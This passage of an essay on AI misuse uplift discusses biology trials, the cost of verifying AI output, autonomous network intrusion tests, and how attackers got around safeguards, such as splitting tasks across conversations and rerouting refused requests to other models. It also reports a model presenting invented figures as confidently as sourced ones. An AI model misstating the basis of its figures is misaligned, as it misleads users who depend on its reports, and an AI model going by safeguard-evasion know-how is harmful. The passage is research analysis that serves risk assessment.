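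In a separate exercise, experts in virology and related fields tried to develop harmful plans with Mythos Preview. Several independently remarked that the model helped most in the areas they knew least about. One cautioned that this might partly be because errors are harder to notice outside one's own field. If so, people's own ratings of uplift will be too high in the areas where they are least able to judge the answers. Much of the companies' evidence consists of such ratings.

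### Pairing biologists with people skilled in using AI

Poor prompting can reduce how much AI helps both novices and experts. Trials can limit this effect by pairing each participant with someone who knows how to use the model. Anthropic did so in an exercise for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with a language model expert for 16 hours on protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists.

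Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic treated this as evidence that the model can substitute for specialist knowledge on at least some tasks. Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Anthropic repeated the exercise later in 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three generalist teams. The specialists did slightly better overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Generalists had done better in the earlier exercise. Each exercise had only five or six teams, so neither ranking is strong evidence of which group does better. The more reliable finding is that the gap was small both times.

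It's harder to say what closed the gap, because neither exercise tested teams without a model or a model without a team. The specialists may have added little because the model already had their knowledge, or because they overruled it when it was right, as experts do in some medical experiments. Expertise did help in one example from the later exercise, where specialists noticed that two parts of a design conflicted, which the model had not pointed out.

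In one trial, five teams used Mythos 5 to try to construct a catastrophic scenario. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work, but experts who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one. Having a skilled AI user was evidently not enough to remove the model's errors.

The system cards also report that Mythos 5 gave figures with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up, so reviewers had to work them out again to tell the difference. The model often identified a flaw in a user's request but carried it out anyway. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that it offered optimistic plans and readily revised them when challenged. Users who didn't know how to challenge it caught fewer of its errors and carried the rest into later work.

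That pattern resembles what Hong and colleagues suspected about their novices, though with much newer models. But it is based on reviewers' impressions, not a count of the errors each kind of user caught. Anthropic also notes that most participants used a version of the model trained without the usual safeguards, and that some of these faults may be worse in that version.

### Newer models tested without people

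Much of the latest evidence comes from testing models alone. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the virology test used by Zhang and colleagues, compared with 27.7% for their novices using 2025 models and about 22% for experts. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's newest flagship model remained highly capable on biology benchmarks, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. Novices using these models would probably do better than the 2025 participants, but we can't tell from these scores by how much. If their habits stayed the same, the gap between their scores and the model's could still grow, as in the earlier example of one user with a better model.

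*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own tests of the model, which include predicting the results of unpublished experiments and inventing new methods of computer analysis. The system card also covers a test by Sequitur Research of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out by itself. That test is relevant to a limit of all the trials with novices, which is that a person had to do the physical work. If automated equipment could do that work under a model's direction, the user's manual skill would matter less, and so would their judgement of each instruction. A simulation can't show that real equipment would get the same results, and the organisms in this one were harmless stand-ins.

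## How the cost of checking AI output differs between kinds of misuse

Most novices in the written biology study tried to check what the models told them. Whether checking helps depends partly on how much effort it takes to find out if an answer is right. That effort varies widely between tasks, so someone misusing a model would catch its mistakes far more easily in some fields than in others.

### When checking is worth the cost

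In the simplest model, a user checks an answer when the expected loss from an error is greater than the cost of checking. The expected loss is the chance that the answer is wrong multiplied by the loss a wrong answer would cause.

Suppose a shop owner asks a model how much import duty to pay on a shipment. One answer in 20 is wrong, and a wrong answer leads to a $400 penalty, so accepting an answer unchecked costs $20 on average. Looking up the official rate takes ten minutes of the owner's time, worth $5, so checking is cheaper. If the only way to check were to hire a customs broker for $60, accepting the answer unchecked would be cheaper.

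This assumes that the check always gives the right result. If the rate tables are so confusing that the owner would catch only one wrong answer in five, checking saves $4 on average and costs $5. The owner might also misread the tables and abandon a right answer one time in ten. Because the model is usually right, those mistakes would cost $38 on average (0.95 × 0.1 × $400), and checking would lose money even if it took no time at all. In general, a check pays when:

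*e* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *e*) × *a* × *L*

Here *e* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches and corrects an error, and *a* is the chance that it makes the user drop a right answer. *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* is the cost of checking. Novices tend to have a low *d* and a high *a*, so a check that is worth making for an expert may not be worth making for a novice.

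People also have less reason to check a more accurate model. Suppose a check costs $5 and catches every error, and each missed error costs $400. The owner should then stop checking once fewer than 1.25% of answers are wrong. If 2% of 1,000 answers are wrong, the owner checks them all for $5,000 and catches all 20 errors. If 1% are wrong, the owner checks nothing and accepts ten errors, which cost $4,000. More errors get through with the better model, but the total cost is lower.

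People act on their own estimates of these quantities, which may be badly wrong, as they were for the lawyers who filed invented citations.

### Mazes with the route drawn in

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* tested a version of this account in which people can also ignore the AI and do the task themselves. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

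On the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw only the suggested exit. On the small and medium mazes, seeing the route made no clear difference. This fits the account, because tracing a drawn route saves much more effort when the maze is hard to solve. In further experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that easier-to-follow explanations reduced overreliance more, and that people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

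Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, so these participants needed only effort to catch a mistake. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, point out that checking usually takes some knowledge of the task as well. They argue that an explanation helps people with an AI do better than either alone only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. Of the 29 results they sorted from earlier experiments, five involved explanations that allowed verification, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either alone. In the other 24, this happened only three times, and in those three cases it also happened without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified the experiments after the results were public, which weakens this evidence.

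A check may be able to prove one answer but not its opposite. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none. A valid route to one exit also doesn't show whether another is nearer.

People seem more likely to accept an AI's output when it is harder to check independently. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, cites earlier evidence of this.

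### Old ciphers and new proofs

Historical ciphers are a harmless example of answers that non-experts can check. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image of a coded letter from 1809. The model deciphered it in six hours. Church didn't believe the result at first, but decided it was "mechanically testable", because a wrong key would almost never produce coherent text that also fitted the history.

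According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period. Church still spent several evenings checking the solution, then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it. Tomokiyo said in October that people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on the list since mid-September.

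The check is reliable only if the message is long enough. In a cipher where each letter stands for another, XQZRB could mean "horse" or "table", and there is no way to tell which from the message alone. In a message of two dozen lines, a wrong key would produce nonsense almost everywhere.

Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, took this into account when choosing a problem, telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to find an unsolved cipher and to avoid any that could have many plausible answers. The model chose two lines of 32 numbers from a book printed in 1653. It worked out that each number indicated a word in one of 32 passages in the book, and that the first letters of those words spelled a rhyming prayer for King Charles II, with 32 letters in each line.

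The model then solved a longer cipher by the same author, except for nine letters that came out as "CONERTHTO". A reader who knows nothing about ciphers can see that this part failed, while an error in a medical answer is rarely so obvious.

A user who can always tell whether an answer is right can't score below the model, and can also ask again whenever an answer is wrong. If a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one right answer. A user who can't recognise the right answer and picks one of the ten at random still has a 20% chance. Real attempts are not independent, since models fail some problems on every attempt, but an easy check can still help more than a moderate improvement in the model.

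These successes don't show how often non-experts are fooled. People publicise the ciphers they solve, and nobody has counted the false solutions that looked convincing. Church and Jaff were also experienced with AI, so poor prompting probably didn't hurt their results much.

In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can test whether every step of a proof follows from fixed logical rules, so the user doesn't have to follow the argument. Willison (2026) describes how OpenAI used an internal version of Astra to solve ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI published the work with versions of the proofs for the checker Lean. It put the cost at under $2,000 per problem, but Willison notes that it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Failed attempts waste money,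 but they don't mislead anyone if a checker rejects them.

A user with a proof checker must still judge whether the formal statement matches the original question. For example, a correct proof about all numbers greater than zero doesn't answer a question that includes zero. OpenAI is also an expert user, so the ten proofs show that checking can be automatic but don't show that novices would know what to check.

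### Students learning Python and game theory

People don't necessarily check AI output more when checking is easy. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) taught 318 university students either Python programming or game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices. Two thirds of the students on each course could use GPT-4o while they studied and did an assignment, and everyone then took an exam without it.

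A Python answer should usually be easier to check, because running a program shows whether it works, while a game theory answer takes reasoning to confirm. Yi and colleagues did not compare the courses this way. They used the chat logs to classify how each student mainly used the model during the assignment.

| Main behaviour | Python | Game theory |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the model's answers | 28 (52%) | 47 (30%) |
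| Tried the problem before asking | 16 (30%) | 47 (30%) |
| Checked or questioned the answers | 5 (9%) | 7 (4%) |
| Corrected the model's mistakes | 0 | 24 (15%) |
| Did not use the model | 5 (9%) | 33 (21%) |

Copying was more common in Python. The most likely reason is that GPT-4o got nearly all the Python problems right, which left almost nothing to correct. When errors are that rare, the cost-benefit account predicts that people will skip even an easy check. But the two courses also had different students, and some students who seemed to copy may have checked the model's program by running it, which would have left much the same chat log as not checking at all.

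Students who tried the problems first, checked the answers or corrected them did better in the exam, while those who copied did little or no better than students without the model. Students who already knew more were more likely to work this way, so checking may not have caused the better results. In game theory, the chance of working this way rose by about 16 percentage points with each step from low to medium to high prior knowledge. The exam measured what students had learned, not how accurate they were with the model's help.

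### Feedback in different kinds of misuse

Someone trying to do harm may only be able to test an answer by acting on it. The main kinds of misuse differ in how much an attempt costs, how dangerous it is, and how quick and clear the result is. The table gives broad generalisations, not measurements.

| | Speed | Cost of an attempt | Clarity | Danger to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software attacks | Often seconds or minutes | Usually low | Usually clear | Detection |
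| Fraud and persuasion | Hours to weeks | Low per message | Clear only over many attempts | Detection |
| Chemistry and biology | Days to months | High | Often ambiguous | Injury or infection, as well as detection |

Software gives the clearest feedback, because a computer either does what the user wanted or doesn't. Schneier's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* quotes the abstract of a study that tests models on 191 codebreaking tasks. The abstract describes cryptanalysis as a clean test of reasoning because software can automatically verify practical attacks. But even in software, some questions have no quick answer. An intruder may know at once that they have entered a network but not whether anyone noticed.

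Fraud and persuasion depend on other people's responses, and a single response is weak evidence of how good a message is. A message may fail because it was badly written or because the recipient was busy. Better evidence requires many recipients. A charity comparing two fundraising letters, one that brings gifts from one person in 1,000 and another that brings gifts from two in 1,000, would have to send about 23,500 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Someone trying to persuade one particular person can't run such a test and may have only one chance.

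In chemistry and biology, AI output is often hard to check because a failure can have several causes. Suppose a beginner grafts apple trees using a model's instructions, which are right 80% of the time. The beginner succeeds 40% of the time with right instructions and never with wrong ones. After one failed graft, there is still a 71% chance that the instructions were right. The chance falls to 59% after two failures and 46% after three. If each graft takes a month to succeed or fail, the beginner still has little idea after three months whether the instructions were right.

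An expert learns more from the same failure. If right instructions work 90% of the time when an expert follows them, a single failure lowers the chance that they were right from 80% to 29%. If a right program runs 99% of the time, a single failure lowers that chance from 80% to 4%. Novices' poor technique therefore makes good advice fail and also makes it harder for them to tell which advice was bad. In the laboratory trial, reviewers had to go through participants' notebooks to find out how many had failed because of an unworkable plan.

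Feedback helps people judge which advisers to trust, as well as whether a single answer is right. In the question-answering experiments, people reliably told good advisers from bad ones only when they learned the right answers. A person attacking software could get this feedback many times a day, while someone doing laboratory work might get it a few times a year.

These differences also affect how serious an error is. When an attempt takes little time and carries little risk, users may not need to judge the answer beforehand, because they can try it and see whether it works. In laboratory work, a mistake could waste months or injure someone, so a reliable check would be worth considerable effort. But a novice may be unable to check the answer reliably, and asking an expert could expose the plan.

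Some checks in each field are easy and others are hard, so the averages can mislead. Someone with no fixed plan could also choose tasks whose results they can recognise, as Jaff did with ciphers.

### Attacks that models carry out by themselves

A model can use feedback without a person's help if the feedback is fast and clear. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, reports such a test. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

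Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public version might refuse the task. No security team was defending the network, so a real company might stop the attack. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

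The models worked alone in this test, so the score doesn't measure whether a novice would have lowered the result by misjudging their output. But it shows that such a user might have very little to judge, because the models tried their own ideas and could drop the ones that failed, whereas in a conversation someone has to decide whether to follow each suggestion. A user who left them to work would have had few chances to accept a wrong step or reject a right one, though one who kept interrupting could still have made the result worse.

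The user would still have to decide whether to believe the final report of success, but that takes far less knowledge than judging each step.

Evidence from real attacks is less specific. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in November 2026, described attacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Alexander Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said AI was making attackers faster and more persistent, increasing the scale of their attacks and lowering their costs, mainly because they can combine widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

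The NCSC also said that the attackers weren't exploiting new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them nothing beyond what a typical attacker could already get. This suggests that much of the benefit so far has been in speed and cost. These statements don't show how many of the attackers were novices, how often their attempts failed, or whether they recognised the models' mistakes. Attacks could rise because more people can tell when a model is right, or because users who judge its output as badly as before can now make many more failed attempts.

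## Whether attackers would lose as much as trial participants

The novices in the biology trials meant no harm, and researchers gave them a task, a deadline and, in the largest laboratory trial, a place to work. Someone planning an attack would be in a different position and could lose more or less than the participants did. Nobody can run a trial with real attackers, so the evidence comes from past weapons programmes, AI companies' records of misuse, and comparisons of attackers' circumstances with the participants'.

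### Secrecy and past failures

The main argument for larger losses is that attackers have to work in secret. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* that secrecy limits how far knowledge can spread within a weapons programme. Her 2014 book of the same name draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, and finds that programmes rarely achieved the expected results, however much their sponsors spent. Much of what the programmes needed was tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people learn through experience and from colleagues but find hard to write down.

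Terrorist groups had the same trouble. Bleek writes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme by a non-state group. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) notes that the member responsible for one key step had relevant written instructions but still failed. Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult.

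This persistence can support either answer. A group that keeps going after repeated failures may be misjudging its own work, but it also gets more attempts, and better advice could make one of them succeed. The cult had no chatbot to question when the instructions didn't work. Its history shows that motivated people can fail even with the right document, but it doesn't show how well they would judge an AI's answers.

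Researchers disagree about how much of this know-how AI can supply. According to a summary of an interview with Ouagrham-Gormley from George Mason University (2024), AI doesn't remove the barrier, because new tools require new expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* distinguishes between kinds of tacit knowledge. A model probably can't give someone muscle memory, but it might supply undocumented tips that an expert could put into words, or combine knowledge from several specialities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models can already provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, and Active Site saw tentative signs of such help in its laboratory trial.

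In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people concerned with biosecurity rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, and learn to recognise common problems in weeks or months, but that diagnosing a failure nobody has documented takes years of experience. An attacker could therefore overcome much of the clumsiness seen in the trial and still be unable to tell whether bad advice had caused a failure.

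The trial results already reflect some of the disadvantages of secrecy. Participants in the laboratory trial could read online forums but not post questions, and they could not email or message anyone for help. An attacker who can't consult a specialist is in much the same position, so it would be wrong to assume a further loss from isolation.

In other ways, the trial was easier than an attack would be. Participants had a working laboratory, materials on request and safety training, and they used models with the safety filters switched off. An attacker may have to settle for a weaker model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher abroad who could use only the company's weakest models for risky virus work because of its filters. Anthropic judged that those models provided mainly clerical help. The researcher may not have intended any harm, but the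 case shows that the best model's score can overstate the help available to a restricted user.

### Time, ability and few prior beliefs

On the other hand, attackers might lose less because they would be more determined. Most of the people who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues were paid by the hour, with no reward for right answers. Someone with a strong motive might spend months learning to use the models. One of the laboratory trial's leaders suggests in an article for METR (2026) that trials may underestimate real-world effects for this reason, and because other people may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

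Heavier users in the laboratory trial were not significantly more likely to succeed, so attackers who spend more time with a model may not do better. Comparing several models wouldn't give attackers an advantage over the participants either, who could do the same in both trials.

Novices might also lose less than experts because they have few beliefs that could lead them to override a right answer. But novices don't always defer to the AI. Members of the public who asked chatbots about medical scenarios dropped right suggestions almost as readily as wrong ones. An attacker who knows no biology may also reject good advice because it conflicts with a plan they already favour.

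A stronger argument is that the average attacker may matter less than the most able few. Suppose 95% of the people who try a difficult task have a 0.1% chance of success, and the other 5% have a 10% chance. The able minority would account for about 84% of the successes. If AI doubled their chances and did nothing for anyone else, the overall success rate would rise from about 0.6% to 1.1%. A trial with 76 people in each group would produce fewer than one success per group on average, so it would almost certainly miss the change.

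How much this matters depends on how many attackers there are. If they were drawn at random from that population, the chance that at least one belonged to the able 5% would be 23% with five attackers and 64% with 20. Real attackers are not a random sample, and we don't know whether they would be more or less able than trial participants.

Developers' own tests can hide a minority of capable users. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans using either its Beam model or Kimi K3, another company's model. One participant's result was far from the rest. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the trial was too small to establish that. If the unusual participant did very well, that result may matter more for assessing the risk than the average. The trial also involved no laboratory work, so even an excellent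 plan might have failed in practice.

### Attackers who leave the work to agents

The best evidence that attackers can avoid these losses comes from software. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed and how much harm could follow. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

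The users' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. Guru and colleagues also found more low- and mid-skill users asking for help inside networks they had already entered, instead of only with preparation. If each step had depended on the user's ability to judge the model's advice, skill would probably have mattered more.

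However, these scores don't measure whether an attack succeeded, and Guru and colleagues say they don't predict whether one will. A user who asked for something dangerous but misunderstood the answer could still get a high score. The researchers also studied only accounts that Anthropic had caught and could describe in enough detail, and better detection may explain part of the increase.

Anthropic's September report contains examples of attacks that succeeded. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI agents carried out or coordinated much of the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Those people still made mistakes. One person running a large operation to steal login details left the address of one of their own servers exposed, along with passwords. Agents can spare attackers from judging each technical step, but attackers can still be careless about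 other things.

Agents are less reliable with specialised biology software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool suited a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic research problem. Agents could operate two of the tools, but most could not do so consistently, and many failures came from mishandling data.

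Lee and colleagues also varied the amount of biological detail in the instructions to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More detail helped with some tasks but not reliably across all of them. Knowing more biology may therefore do little to reduce elicitation loss when the agent's problem is with the software. An expert could still be better at noticing wrong results, but this test did not measure that.

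### Three users of the same model

The formula for the assisted score shows how much an attacker's loss depends on their habits. The table uses invented rates for an expert and two novices, one who accepts nearly everything and one who often overrules the model. After rejecting a right answer, the novices reach it on their own 10% of the time and the expert 70%. After rejecting a wrong answer, the novices find the right one 5% of the time and the expert 40%. The last column gives the chance of getting ten questions in a row right with the stronger model, if errors are independent.

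| | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Score with a 60% accurate model | Score with a 90% accurate model | Ten right in a row (90% model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential novice | 98% | 95% | 59% | 88% | 29% |
| Sceptical novice | 75% | 60% | 47% | 70% | 3% |
| Expert | 80% | 40% | 66% | 87% | 25% |
| Model alone | – | – | 60% | 90% | 35% |

The deferential novice overrelies on the model more than anyone else in the table but scores within two points of it. The sceptical novice catches more of its errors but scores 20 points below the stronger model because they replace so many right answers with wrong ones. We therefore can't predict much about attackers' losses from their lack of expertise alone, since their readiness to defer matters at least as much.

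The last column matters for projects in which one mistake can ruin the result. Modest differences on a single question become large over ten, and the sceptical novice almost never gets all ten right. Even someone who copied the model every time would fail about two times in three. The column overstates the difficulty when people can see that a step has failed and try again, as they often can with software, but it is more accurate when errors stay hidden until the end.

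The deferential novice gains most from moving to the stronger model, scoring 29 points higher, compared with 23 for the sceptical novice and 21 for the expert. The trial participants seem to have been between the two novices. Zhang and colleagues describe them as generally highly deferential, but most also tried to check what the models told them. There is no comparable evidence on would-be attackers.

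### Whether trials should study novices or experts

Some people argue that novice trials test the wrong group. Trained people can ask better questions and recognise better answers, so they could benefit from a new model years before a trial shows novices succeeding. Past attacks give this argument some support. American investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, and Aum Shinrikyo's members included people with scientific degrees.

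*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI can fill gaps in knowledge for someone trained in a neighbouring field, while a specialist mainly gains speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. People from neighbouring fields may be the greater worry, because they already have laboratory skills and lack only some of the knowledge. In Anthropic's exercises, general microbiologists working with a model did about as well as specialists, which fits this concern, but the exercises were very small.

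The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would attempt mass murder if they could. That would mean 300 potential attackers among 300 million people, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. For the two groups to produce the same number of successful attacks, a potential attacker with a doctorate would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

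A ratio that high is possible, since a novice's chance may be close to zero. Biology graduates are a large group in between. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022. Ten years at that rate would produce about 1.3 million graduates, including one or two potential attackers if one person in a million is one. These graduates would need only about 230 times a novice's chance of success to matter as much as novices do as a group. The calculation assumes that training has no effect on the desire to do harm, which nobody has established.

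There are also practical reasons to study novices. The METR article points out that expert teams are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define when the task is to design something new instead of following an established method. It still calls for researchers to start piloting expert studies now. Some already exist. For example, Gupta and colleagues report that a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts found no significant uplift from Claude 3. But that model is now very old, and the trial was a written test, which can't show how much AI would help an experienced person in the lab.

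Novice trials are still useful because they show how often beginners succeed, which experts disagreed about before the laboratory trial. Forecasters also think the results indicate real risk, though not in direct proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift. Novice trials can help estimate how many more people might become capable of an attack, but they can't rule out a serious increase in what trained people could do.

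### Which losses probably carry over

Failures of execution are the most likely to carry over to attackers doing physical work. Harmful intent doesn't make a beginner better at manual tasks, and attackers would also have to find equipment and materials in secret, which the trial participants didn't. Months of practice could reduce the simpler failures, so attackers could do better than participants did in an eight-week trial.

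Attackers would probably avoid some of the elicitation loss, because they could practise and because newer models cope better with badly written questions, as Rodriguez and colleagues found. But attackers also have a reason to withhold information from the model, which the trial participants did not. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for weapons and split the work across many conversations to hide its purpose. A model given only part of a project can't easily detect that the parts don't fit together, so some attackers could lose more than the trial participants did.

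How much people lose by misjudging AI outputs depends most on feedback. People attacking software get quick results and can leave many of the steps to an agent, so they probably lose less than trial participants did. In biology, where failures are harder to interpret, the loss is more likely to persist, even for novices who compare several models.

Even fairly clear feedback may show that something failed without showing why. The group in Yemen test-fired a rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, its members were asking Claude for an explanation, which they would then have to judge. They already had weapons expertise, so their experience is weak evidence about novices.

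Losses from rejecting right answers are the least dependable protection, because an attacker can avoid them by deferring to the model more. An attacker who accepts every answer still repeats the model's mistakes, but better models make fewer of them. Neither kind of loss gives much reassurance about a future model that is nearly always right and can do most of the work itself.

### Misleading answers as a safeguard

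If attackers can't tell right answers from wrong ones, a developer could give them wrong answers on purpose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers may deter misuse more than refusals do. Users who get a refusal know they have met a safeguard and may look for help elsewhere. A misleading answer can make users more confident while they waste time on an approach that won't work.

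Some evidence supports the first part of this argument. Anthropic found that a platform serving virologists in places where Claude isn't available had begun sending another company's model requests that Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic did not say whether the other model answered. The planted-error experiments support the second part, since even trained doctors often followed wrong advice.

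But Zhang and colleagues did not test the proposal, since no group in their study received deliberately misleading answers. Someone who compared several models might also notice that one answer differed from the rest. Once people knew that a developer gave misleading answers, determined users would have more reason to check. In software, many false answers would fail within minutes.

A more serious objection is that the developer would also mislead innocent people. Suppose a million people use a model for biology and ten of them are attackers. A filter that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag nine attackers and about 10,000 legitimate users. Those 10,000 would know to look elsewhere if the model refused to answer, but if it misled them, some could lose months of work or have a laboratory accident without knowing that the model was the cause.

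Better filters would reduce this harm but probably not eliminate it, because the answer to the same biological question can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. All five biology cases in Anthropic's report involved working scientists, and the company did not claim that any of them intended harm. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder that studying the pathogens in these cases was not suspicious in itself. Another expert said the cases could involve legitimate researchers getting around restrictions on their country.

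Deliberate deception would also make honest answers less useful. People who know that a model sometimes gives suspected attackers false answers have good reason to doubt its correct ones, because they can't tell whether it has misclassified them. This would encourage underreliance among the scientists and doctors who stand to gain most from a good model. The policy would also work best in fields where users can't easily check an answer, which is where it would do the most harm to people deceived by mistake.

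Anthropic favours open restrictions and argues that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. Vetted scientists would get the model's real answer, while everyone else would get a recognisable refusal. This is easier to defend than deception, but it depends on keeping attackers out. After Anthropic banned the operator of the platform for virologists, it was back within days.
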